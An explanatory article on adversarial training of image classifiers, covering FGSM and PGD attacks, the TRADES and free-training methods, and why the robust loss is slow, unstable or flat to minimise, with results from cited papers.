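# Reading the training curves of adversarially robust classifiers

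## How adversarial training works and what its curves record

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier to resist small, deliberate changes in its inputs. During training, an attack procedure alters each input to raise the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce), and the classifier learns from the altered inputs. According to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026), researchers widely regard this as the de facto approach to training robust models. Most of the work concerns image classifiers and uses a few standard labelled datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes).

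A training log records a classifier's loss and accuracy for each epoch, or pass through the training data. In adversarial training, several of the curves plotted from this log depend on an attack as well as the classifier. The same network can score 56% or 46% on the same images, depending on how thorough the attack's search is.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after an unnoticeable change. The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which changed each input value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit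 image can store.

The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). For images, it usually caps the change in each pixel channel, and the altered values must also stay within the valid pixel range. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each red, green or blue value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Some papers write this budget as 8 or 0.031. Other experiments instead cap the Euclidean length of the whole change, so their budgets are on a different scale.

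Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

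Random noise mostly cancels out in such a sum, so training on noisy images gives little protection against adversarial examples. In a comparison on MNIST with a budget of 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Two networks trained on images with random noise of up to that size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. A larger network trained adversarially misclassified 17.9%.

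### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over inputs x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at x with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation δ could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel channel. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and its value is the worst-case loss; the outer minimisation is the trainer's problem. The formulation is appealing because a worst-case loss close to zero on an input guarantees that no perturbation of that input within the budget can fool the classifier.

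For a linear model the inner problem has an exact answer. In logistic regression with labels +1 and −1 and no bias term, Feng and Paudice write the worst-case loss on one example as

ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

where w is the vector of weights and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The attacker's whole contribution is the term ε‖w‖₁. Deep networks have no such formula. Their loss has many separate local maxima within the budget, and an attack finds one of them without proof that it is the highest. Any loss computed with an attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and any robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) is an upper bound on the true figure.

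### The attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel channel to increase the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every channel by the full budget in that direction. This is the worst perturbation within the budget for logistic regression, but for a deep network it relies on the assumption that the loss stays roughly linear out to the edge of the budget.

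Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. The step size is α, and Π clips each channel to within ε of its original value. PGD-10 takes ten steps. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of the same size and tested them with twenty.

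One of their networks correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% of those altered by FGSM, 50.0% of those altered by seven-step PGD and 45.8% of those altered by twenty-step PGD. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the paper also states the attack and its number of steps.

### One training step

A training step in the form that Mądry and colleagues used goes as follows:

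1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run the training attack on every image.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient. The learning rate sets the distance.

Training then attacks the next batch using the updated weights, because adversarial examples made against earlier weights, even those from the previous epoch, may no longer fool the network. Goodfellow and colleagues had already regenerated their examples continually, but they gave equal weight to the losses on clean and adversarial images. The attack is also the computationally intensive part of training, because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

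Step 3 treats the altered images as constants when computing the gradient, even though they depend on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if δ maximises the inner problem, then stepping against the gradient at that fixed δ reduces the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximiser, but networks with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and relied on experiments to show that the method works anyway.

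### TRADES

Many later papers use a variant called TRADES, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from a simple decomposition. Robust error is the sum of natural error (inputs the classifier gets wrong with no attack) and boundary error (inputs it gets right, but which lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across). The TRADES objective has a term for each:

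min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The accuracy term, L(f(x), y), compares the prediction on the clean image with the label. The smoothness term compares the predictions on the clean and altered images and does not use the label. The factor 1/λ sets the balance between them. With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, increasing 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

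The training attack uses ten steps of PGD to increase the smoothness term. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the two predictions are identical at the clean image and the gradient there is zero. The TRADES training loss is a weighted sum of two quantities, so it cannot be compared directly with the robust loss from ordinary PGD training.

### The curves in a training log

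A reasonably full log of adversarial training holds the following curves.

| Curve | Data | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training loss | Training batches | Training attack |
| Robust training accuracy | Training batches | Training attack |
| Clean accuracy | Unaltered images, training or held-out | None |
| Robust held-out loss | Images kept out of training | Evaluation attack |
| Robust held-out accuracy | Images kept out of training | Evaluation attack |

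The robust training curves need no extra computation, because each training step already produces the values they plot. Each point is usually an average over an epoch, during which the weights keep changing. The held-out curves need a separate attack on images the network has not trained on, normally with the weights fixed at the end of an epoch. This evaluation attack may be identical to the training attack or stronger. Rice and colleagues used PGD-10 for both in most of their experiments, and they plot error instead of accuracy, so a falling curve means improvement.

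Held-out images may come from the test set or a validation set. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation, because choosing the best epoch by test score leaks information from the test set into the choice. Many papers also report a result under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, but usually only for the finished model.

Clean accuracy is a poor proxy for the robust curves. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the clean validation error of their MNIST network leveled off while its adversarial validation error was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

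The learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the learning rate changes during training, also shapes every curve. Rice and colleagues mainly used a piecewise schedule, in which the rate starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150, out of 200. A sudden bend in the loss at epoch 100 may therefore come from the schedule rather than from the data or the attack. A cosine schedule lowers the rate smoothly to zero. A cyclic schedule raises it to a peak and then lowers it; theirs peaked at 0.2 two-fifths of the way through training.

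The other is weight averaging. Some training runs keep a second copy of the weights, an exponential moving average (EMA), and refresh it after every update:

average ← β · average + (1 − β) · current weights

With β = 0.999, the average reflects roughly the last thousand updates. It does not affect the updates, but practitioners often evaluate it and release it as the final model. The held-out curves may then be measured on the averaged weights and the training curves on the current weights, so a gap between them can come partly from comparing two different models.

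### The reference value ln K

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. A classifier that gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K has a loss of ln K on every image. That is 2.303 for ten classes, 4.605 for a hundred and 6.908 for a thousand.

A newly initialised network usually starts near this value. Calvin University's course notebook *MNIST with PyTorch* includes an exercise on why the loss before training is about 2.3, and a lab exercise at Czech Technical University recommends checking the initial loss against the same formula. The first logged loss is often lower because it is averaged over an epoch, during which the network has already learned something. In the Calvin notebook, which uses ordinary training, it is 2.039.

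A classifier that ignores its input gives the same answer before and after any perturbation, so no attack can raise its loss. If it guesses uniformly over the K classes, its clean, robust and worst-case losses all equal ln K. A robust loss above ln K is therefore worse than the classifier could achieve by ignoring the image. Confident mistakes under attack can easily push the loss above that level. For example, a probability of 0.01 on the correct class gives a loss of 4.6.

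However, a network can have an average loss near ln K without guessing, so the loss has to be read alongside the accuracy. With ten classes, a network that is certain and correct on half the images, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 on the other half, also has an average loss of about 2.3. Its accuracy is 50%, compared with 10% for uniform guessing.

### A falling loss as evidence of robustness

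Mądry and colleagues published some of the first influential curves of this kind, plotting the cross-entropy on adversarial training examples while their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD. Both curves fell steadily, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 wherever the learning rate decreased. The researchers took this as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem and producing "an increasingly robust classifier".

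Madry et al. had reasons to trust the attack used to produce the curve. For individual test images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses than PGD. They also tested the finished networks separately. Under their hardest PGD attacks, accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST (100 steps, 20 restarts) and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 (20 steps).

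Similar reasoning would have failed badly in another case from the same paper. The table compares the accuracy of two copies of the same wide network on CIFAR-10 test images. One copy was trained against FGSM and the other against seven-step PGD.

| Training attack | Clean | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

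The FGSM-trained network looks far better when judged by FGSM alone, and it even classifies FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, but it has no robustness to PGD. Someone who logged only accuracy under the training attack would have picked the wrong model.

Mądry and colleagues inferred growing robustness from a falling adversarial loss. That inference requires the attack to stay close to the true maximum loss throughout training, and the gains to carry over to new images and to robust accuracy. The logged loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it can fall because the classifier has become harder to fool or because the attack has become weaker. It also covers only the training images, and it is based on the probability of the correct class, whereas robust accuracy counts correct classifications.

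## Why the adversarial loss is slow and unstable to minimise

Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training for two reasons. Each weight update takes several times as much computation, and it makes less reliable progress because the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Researchers have found ways to reduce the extra computation. The less reliable progress comes from the shape of the worst-case loss and occurs even in a model with one weight.

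### The cost of an update

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient with respect to the weights. A K-step PGD attack adds K more forward-backward passes, so each update takes K + 1 in total. FGSM therefore needs twice the compute of ordinary training, seven-step PGD eight times and PGD-10 eleven times.

Measured times come close to this count. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported 780 minutes for ordinary training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for training with seven-step PGD, which is 6.9 times as long. The method was too expensive for most groups to use on ImageNet, where two earlier projects had used 53 and 128 GPUs.

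Evaluation also takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch of seven-step training takes 400,000 single-image forward-backward passes. Running PGD-20 on all 10,000 test images after each epoch adds another 200,000, or half as many again. This gives researchers a reason to plot held-out curves with a weaker attack or on fewer images, and to save the strongest attacks for the finished model.

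### Free adversarial training

A PGD attack discards most of what its backward passes compute. To find the gradient with respect to the image, a backward pass has to work back through every layer, and the gradient with respect to the weights shares most of the same chain-rule terms. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues uses both gradients from each pass:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
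2. Move the weights against the weight gradient.
3. Move the perturbation by ε along the sign of the image gradient, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat these steps m times on the same batch, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

Every pass now updates the weights, so the attack adds almost no computation. The method divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates constant. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

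| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, the free method matched seven-step PGD in about a seventh of the time. Across five runs, its robust accuracy under a PGD-20 attack with 20 restarts was 46.5%, with a spread of 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, free training with m = 8 reached 25.9% under PGD-20, compared with 22.8% for seven-step PGD. Training an ImageNet model with the free method took two days on four GPUs.

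A network that sees the same batch many times in a row may forget what it learned from others. When Shafahi and colleagues replayed batches in ordinary training, large values of m sharply reduced accuracy. The attack is also less exact than PGD, because each perturbation step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update, and the first pass on a new batch uses a perturbation made for different images. The robust training loss in a free run therefore averages over attacks of uneven quality and is not comparable with the loss from a PGD run.

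Epochs are also not always comparable across training curves, because free training makes more weight updates per epoch. *SORA* (2026) includes a free-training baseline with m = 8 and 10 epochs, which has as many weight updates as 80 ordinary epochs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also trained its robust models with the free method.

"Free" is relative to ordinary training with the same number of updates, which took 13 hours in the run above. *Fast is better than free* (2020) objected that ordinary CIFAR-10 training can take minutes, while the free method still needed more than ten hours. Another approach, YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), saves computation inside the attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* explains that when the weights are fixed, the perturbation enters the network only through its first layer, so YOPO reuses the gradient at that layer's output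 for several attack steps instead of running the whole network each time. On the same architecture, Shafahi and colleagues found almost no difference in robustness between the two methods, with both at 48.0% under PGD-20.

### A kink in a one-parameter loss

Cheaper passes do not make the loss easier to minimise. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrated the difficulty with a model that has a single weight θ and a single input, x = 1. Its clean loss is

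log(1 + exp(θx))

which falls smoothly towards zero as θ becomes more negative. An attacker who may shift x by up to ε can raise θx by ε|θ|, whatever the sign of θ. The worst-case loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|))

The attacker's best choice is x = 1 + ε when θ is positive and x = 1 − ε when θ is negative. As θ increases through zero, this choice switches and the slope of the loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2.

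| Budget ε | Slope just left of θ = 0 | Slope just right of θ = 0 | Where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Towards θ = −∞ |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Towards θ = −∞ |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | At θ = 0 |

The size of the jump equals ε. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can only reduce x to 0.4, so a negative θ still gives the right answer. Gradient descent still moves θ in the right direction, but the slope just past zero is 0.2 instead of 0.5. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can turn x into −0.2, and a negative θ no longer helps. The model then minimises its loss by setting θ to zero and ignoring its input, which gives the loss for guessing between two classes, ln 2 or 0.693. Liu and colleagues proved that linear classifiers with three or more classes also minimise their loss by ignoring the input once the budget is large enough.

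The second case also shows why gradient descent has trouble settling. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and θ is just above zero. The slope of 1.1 moves θ to about −0.11, where the loss is 0.704. The slope there is about −0.1, so each step moves θ back by 0.01, and it takes about eleven steps to return to zero and overshoot again. A plot of the loss would show a small jump followed by a slow decline, repeated for as long as training continued. In ordinary training, the steps shrink near a smooth minimum because the gradient does, but here the slopes stay the same size right up to the minimum, so only a lower learning rate makes the jumps smaller.

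### Gradient scattering

For larger models, Liu and colleagues bounded how much the gradient of the worst-case loss can differ between two settings of the weights:

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε L_θx

L_θθ limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights change, and L_θx limits how fast it changes as the input changes. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term on the right vanishes but the second remains, because the attacker may choose very different perturbations for two almost identical networks, and two inputs within the budget can lie up to 2ε apart. In the one-parameter example, the local value of L_θx at zero is 0.5, so the extra term equals ε, the size of the jump.

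The researchers called this effect gradient scattering. The worst-case loss stays continuous, so a very small weight update can change it only slightly, but the gradient measured before the update may be a poor guide to the slope after it.

They also derived a limit on how large the gradients of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small batches of data, are likely to be late in a long run. For any γ of at least 2,

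P(‖∇L_ε‖ > γ ε L_θx) < 4 / (γ² − 2γ + 4)

For example, the probability of a gradient larger than 4εL_θx is below one third, and for 10εL_θx it is below 5%. The result guarantees that gradients shrink to zero only when there is no attacker, since ε is then zero. It does not prove that gradients stay large under attack, because an upper limit on their size still allows small ones. The derivation also assumes a smooth network, which ReLU networks are not, although Liu and colleagues argued that the same scattering affects them.

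### Measurements on trained networks

The researchers then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different budgets, using PGD to estimate the worst-case loss. Over the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training and grew with the budget in adversarial training. Early in training, however, larger budgets gave smaller gradients.

The late gradients fit the theory but don't test it directly, because the theorem concerns the gradient over all the data, while the researchers measured gradients on small batches, which also contain sampling noise. Adversarial training increases that noise. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that the gradient's norm and variance are both larger than in ordinary training, and links the higher variance to slower convergence of SGD with momentum, the usual optimiser.

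Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing perturbations. They shifted a trained network's weights by the same small amount in two opposite directions, then attacked both versions. When the shifts were along a random direction, robust error did not change and the two sets of perturbations were very similar. When they were along the direction of greatest curvature in the loss, robust error rose sharply and the perturbations were much less alike. Abrupt changes in the attack therefore occur in real networks, in the directions where the loss is hardest to minimise.

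Liu and colleagues also estimated the twenty largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Larger budgets led to larger eigenvalues, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in the scale of the loss.

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical reason for this in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*. If the budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the attacker adds a term ε‖w‖ inside the logistic loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This term has a curvature of ε/‖w‖ in every direction at right angles to w, so curvature grows with the budget. Random noise does not have this effect because it does not always increase the loss. The proof is narrow because it assumes that the loss reaches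 its minimum on every data point separately, and the condition they derive from this can hold only if the perturbation is as long as the input itself. Their experiments with ResNet-18, which also found sharper losses at larger budgets, are better evidence for ordinary image budgets.

Some images may also contribute more to this difficulty than others. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (Cheng, Xin et al., 2022) derives an approximate formula in which a multi-step attack multiplies an image's influence on the weights by e^A. The exponent A grows with the strength of the attack, the sensitivity of the network's output to the image, and the curvature of the loss at that output, which is greatest when the network is unsure. An image's influence is multiplied by 2.7 when A = 1 and by 20 when A = 3. A few images the network is unsure about could therefore dominate an update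 and pull the weights back and forth.

The derivation treats the network as linear around each image and leaves out the limit on the perturbation's size. Cheng and colleagues also showed that the normalised steps in common attacks reduce the imbalance. PGD uses such steps, so the exponential factor probably overstates the effect in standard adversarial training.

### What Danskin's theorem justifies

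Danskin's theorem describes when training may treat the perturbation as fixed while it updates the weights. Let Φ(θ, δ) be the loss with weights θ and perturbation δ, and let f(θ) be its maximum over all allowed perturbations. The theorem gives the rate at which f changes when the weights move in a direction v:

D_v f(θ) = max over δ in S*(θ) of ⟨v, ∇_θ Φ(θ, δ)⟩

S*(θ) is the set of perturbations that reach the maximum, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. If there is only one such perturbation, f has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of Φ at that perturbation. The standard training step is then sound if the learning rate is small enough.

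If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the formula takes the largest rate of change among them, so a direction reduces the worst-case loss only if it reduces the loss at all of them. Mądry and colleagues had concluded that any one of them is enough, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Even with a perfect attack, a step against the gradient can increase the worst-case loss, and reducing the learning rate does not help.

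Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the gradients at them are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The attack returns the first one, and training moves the weights by −η(1, 2), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss at the first perturbation falls by 5η, but the loss at the second rises by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises by 3η. A step of −η(1, 0), which uses the average of the two gradients, would reduce both losses by η.

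Latorre and colleagues built a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this idea. DDi computes gradients at several adversarial examples and looks for the linear combination that gives the steepest descent (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 2024).

Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause similar trouble. If the second perturbation in the example starts with a loss lower by d, the step still raises the worst-case loss whenever 3η is greater than d. Near ties seem to be common. In the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher, who helped develop DDi, showed that attacks from different starting points find perturbations that are far apart but have similarly high losses.

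*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also points out that when an attack misses the maximum, the gradient at the solution it finds may be zero, which stops training altogether. A simple example is the loss Φ = θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst perturbation is δ = 1, and the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ is 1, but an attack that stops at δ = 0 gives a gradient of zero.

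PGD training can still make progress in practice, even though some of its steps increase the worst-case loss. In the two-perturbation example, the next attack would find the second perturbation, whose loss is now higher, and the next update would reduce it. The worst-case loss rises and then falls by more than it rose, and after both updates each loss is 2η below where it started.

On CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD in early training and was more stable, but only for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling a network's internal signals). For the usual networks, with ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better. Latorre and colleagues said current theory could not explain why.

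### Losses that never settle into a steady fall

In real training, random batches and imperfect attacks can both make the loss go up. Feng and Paudice studied a setting without either. They analysed logistic regression, for which the worst-case loss has an exact formula, and updated the weights using all the data at once with a constant step size. They also assumed that some linear classifier gets every training point right under every allowed perturbation, so the loss can get as close to zero as desired.

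Earlier work that Feng and Paudice cite shows that when this problem has no attacker, large steps may make the loss rise and fall at first, but after some point it never rises again. With a step size suited to a training run of T steps, the final loss can be as low as roughly 1/T².

Feng and Paudice proved that neither property holds for adversarial training. For any per-coordinate budget ε between 0 and 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, they constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps, whatever the step size, remains above a positive value that depends only on ε. If training on this dataset continues forever, the loss also rises infinitely often.

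The dataset contains a single example. Its first coordinate is 2, and each of its 16T⁴ other coordinates is 1/(4T²), which is smaller than the budget. The attacker can reverse the sign of any small coordinate, so the best weight for each of them is zero. As in the one-parameter model, gradient descent cannot hold a weight at zero because the slope changes abruptly there and each step overshoots.

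The oscillating weights do a lot of harm together because there are so many of them. With a large step size η, over T steps, the first coordinate adds at most 4ηT to the margin (the classifier's score for the correct label under the worst perturbation), while the others together subtract at least ηεT²/2. The theorem requires T to be greater than 64/ε, so the amount subtracted is more than eight times the amount added. The margin therefore stays negative, and the loss stays above ln 2. A very small step size avoids large oscillations, but the first weight then barely grows in T steps.

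This is an extreme worst case. For T = 100, the example needs 1.6 billion coordinates, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not predict how long training on a typical dataset will take.

Feng and Paudice also proved that, on any fixed dataset that meets their assumptions, the loss after t steps is at most of order 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. This is compatible with the previous result because the constant in the bound depends on the dataset. The loss eventually becomes small on every such dataset, but for any given number of steps, there is a dataset that needs more. The loss can also rise repeatedly while staying below the bound.

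The classifier's direction converges even more slowly. A linear classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weight vector, which gradient descent turns towards the direction with the largest margin under attack. The remaining error shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps, and Feng and Paudice gave a two-point dataset on which it shrinks no faster. That expression is 0.24 after ten thousand steps and 0.19 after a million. The classifier can therefore still be changing when the loss is low.

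### Exact dynamics in high dimensions

A second theoretical approach is to keep the randomness of SGD but use data simple enough for exact prediction. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies linear and other simple models trained on data from Gaussian distributions, with a new example at every step. As the number of dimensions grows, random variation between runs averages out, and differential equations predict the entire curve of the adversarial loss.

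One case is least-squares regression, in which a linear model with weights θ predicts a number. If r is the error on a clean example and the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the attacker can increase the size of the error by ε‖θ‖. The worst-case loss is then

½ (|r| + ε‖θ‖)²

In ordinary least squares with noiseless labels, the gradient shrinks with the error, so a suitable constant learning rate brings the model steadily closer to the solution. Under attack, the gradient's size remains proportional to ε‖θ‖ even when r is almost zero, and its main part reverses direction when r changes sign. At r = 0, the worst positive and negative perturbations are equally harmful, so Danskin's theorem no longer gives a single gradient. Sabelli proved that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser in this problem.

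Choosing the best learning rate at every step does not fully solve the problem either, even in this model. The rate that reduces the adversarial loss most in the next step can differ from the rate that brings the weights closest to the solution. The difference between the two rates depends partly on how much more the data vary in some directions than in others.

### Two findings about sharpness

Sharpness usually indicates whether gradient descent will be stable. With a step size of η, the loss on a smooth problem falls at every step as long as sharpness stays below 2/η. In ordinary full-batch training, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and hover there, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

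Feng and Paudice found a different pattern in adversarial training. Sharpness rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below 2/η. They saw this on CIFAR-10 in four kinds of network and with several attacks. When they replaced the attack with small random perturbations, the usual edge-of-stability pattern returned, so changing the data at every step was not enough to cause the different pattern.

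They also reproduced the effect in a regression model whose prediction is the product of two parameters, a and b. Without an attacker, the loss is zero whenever a or b is zero, and gradient descent with step size η stops at a point with a sharpness near 2/η. An attacker who can shift a by up to ε makes every solution with a non-zero b vulnerable, so only points with b = 0 remain optimal. Gradient descent then stops where the sharpness is at most of order η + ε². For a step size of 0.01 and a small ε, this is far below the edge-of-stability level of 2/η = 200.

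This seems to conflict with the sharper minima that Liu and colleagues found at larger budgets, but the two groups made different comparisons.

| | Liu and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | SGD on small batches | Gradient descent on all the data |
| Loss function | Cross-entropy | Mean squared error |
| Main attack | PGD | FGSM |
| Comparison | Trained networks with different budgets | Sharpness during training, with and without an attack |

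The loss function may account for much of the difference. The curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as a network becomes certain of the correct answers, which happens more easily in ordinary training than in adversarial training. Mean squared error keeps its curvature even when the fit is perfect. Full-batch training also pushes the ordinary network's sharpness up to 2/η, so the adversarial network can be less sharp by comparison. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is a conjecture.

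Both groups also held the adversarial examples fixed when they computed the Hessian, because tracking how the attack responds to the weights would take too much computation. Their measurements therefore leave out the kinks. In the one-parameter model with a budget of 1.2, the curvature is 0.01 just left of zero and 1.21 just right of it, but neither value includes the jump of 1.2 in the slope at zero. A sharpness below 2/η implies that a step will reduce the loss on the current adversarial examples, but the next attack may find worse ones, so the robust loss can still rise.

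## Why the loss can stay flat at the start of training

In some adversarial training runs, the robust training loss starts near ln K, the loss from guessing uniformly among K classes, and stays there for hundreds or thousands of updates while the network gives nearly the same prediction for every image. Some of these runs eventually leave the plateau and train normally, while others never do, and their loss curves look alike during the plateau.

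### A weak signal under attack

The output of a newly initialised network barely changes with its input, so an attack can raise its loss only slightly. Liu and colleagues measured the robust loss of networks with random weights. On CIFAR-10, the average was 2.303 with no attack and 2.307 with an attack budget of 8/255. On MNIST, it rose from 2.303 to 2.343 with a budget of 0.4.

To reduce its loss, the network has to start using the image, which also gives the attacker something to exploit. Even a pattern weakly related to the label lowers the loss in ordinary training, but in adversarial training a pattern helps only if the attacker cannot cancel it within the budget. Even when it does help, the gradient can be much smaller than in ordinary training. In the one-weight model, for example, a budget of 0.6 cut the slope towards the right answer from 0.5 to 0.2.

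Liu and colleagues tracked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 through their first 2,000 updates, which is about five epochs with batches of 128.

| Quantity | Smaller budgets | Larger budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Larger | Smaller |
| Robust training error | Falls quickly | Falls slowly |
| Distance from the initial weights | Grows quickly | Grows slowly |

The same pattern appeared on MNIST over the first 500 updates. On CIFAR-10, the plateau was temporary at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained with the budget held constant at that value finished with 45% robust accuracy.

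### The constant-classifier theorem

For a linear classifier, the loss at the plateau can be the lowest possible, as Liu and colleagues' theorem about ignoring the input implies. Their classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixels. If all the weights are zero, every class gets the same score and the loss is ln K, whatever the image or the budget. Increasing the budget never lowers the loss at other weights, so as it grows, fewer directions away from zero reduce the loss. Above some threshold, none do, and the constant classifier is optimal.

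A simple case shows why such a threshold exists. Suppose the budget is large enough for the attacker to set every pixel in every image to zero. Every class then gets a score of zero, so the worst-case loss is at least ln K for any choice of weights.

The theorem does not apply directly to deep networks. A linear classifier's loss is convex in its weights, so if no small step away from zero reduces the loss, no large step does either. A deep network's loss is not convex, so it can be flat near the initial weights even though much better weights exist far away. A plateau therefore does not prove that the task is impossible.

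At very large budgets, however, the task is impossible for any classifier. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) gives the example of two equally likely inputs with different labels. If the attacker can turn one into the other, the best robust classifier gives both the same label. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. With K equally common classes, the worst-case loss then cannot fall below ln K.

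At a budget of 0.5, a training loss well below ln K means the attack is too weak. Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network with this budget and reached a training loss of about 0.6. The network's accuracy was 80% under the training attack but only 14–20% under their strongest attack. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is far below 0.5.

### Dead layers

In networks with ReLU units, the plateau can become permanent. A unit is dead if its input is negative for every training image. Its output and slope are then always zero, so its incoming weights receive no gradient.

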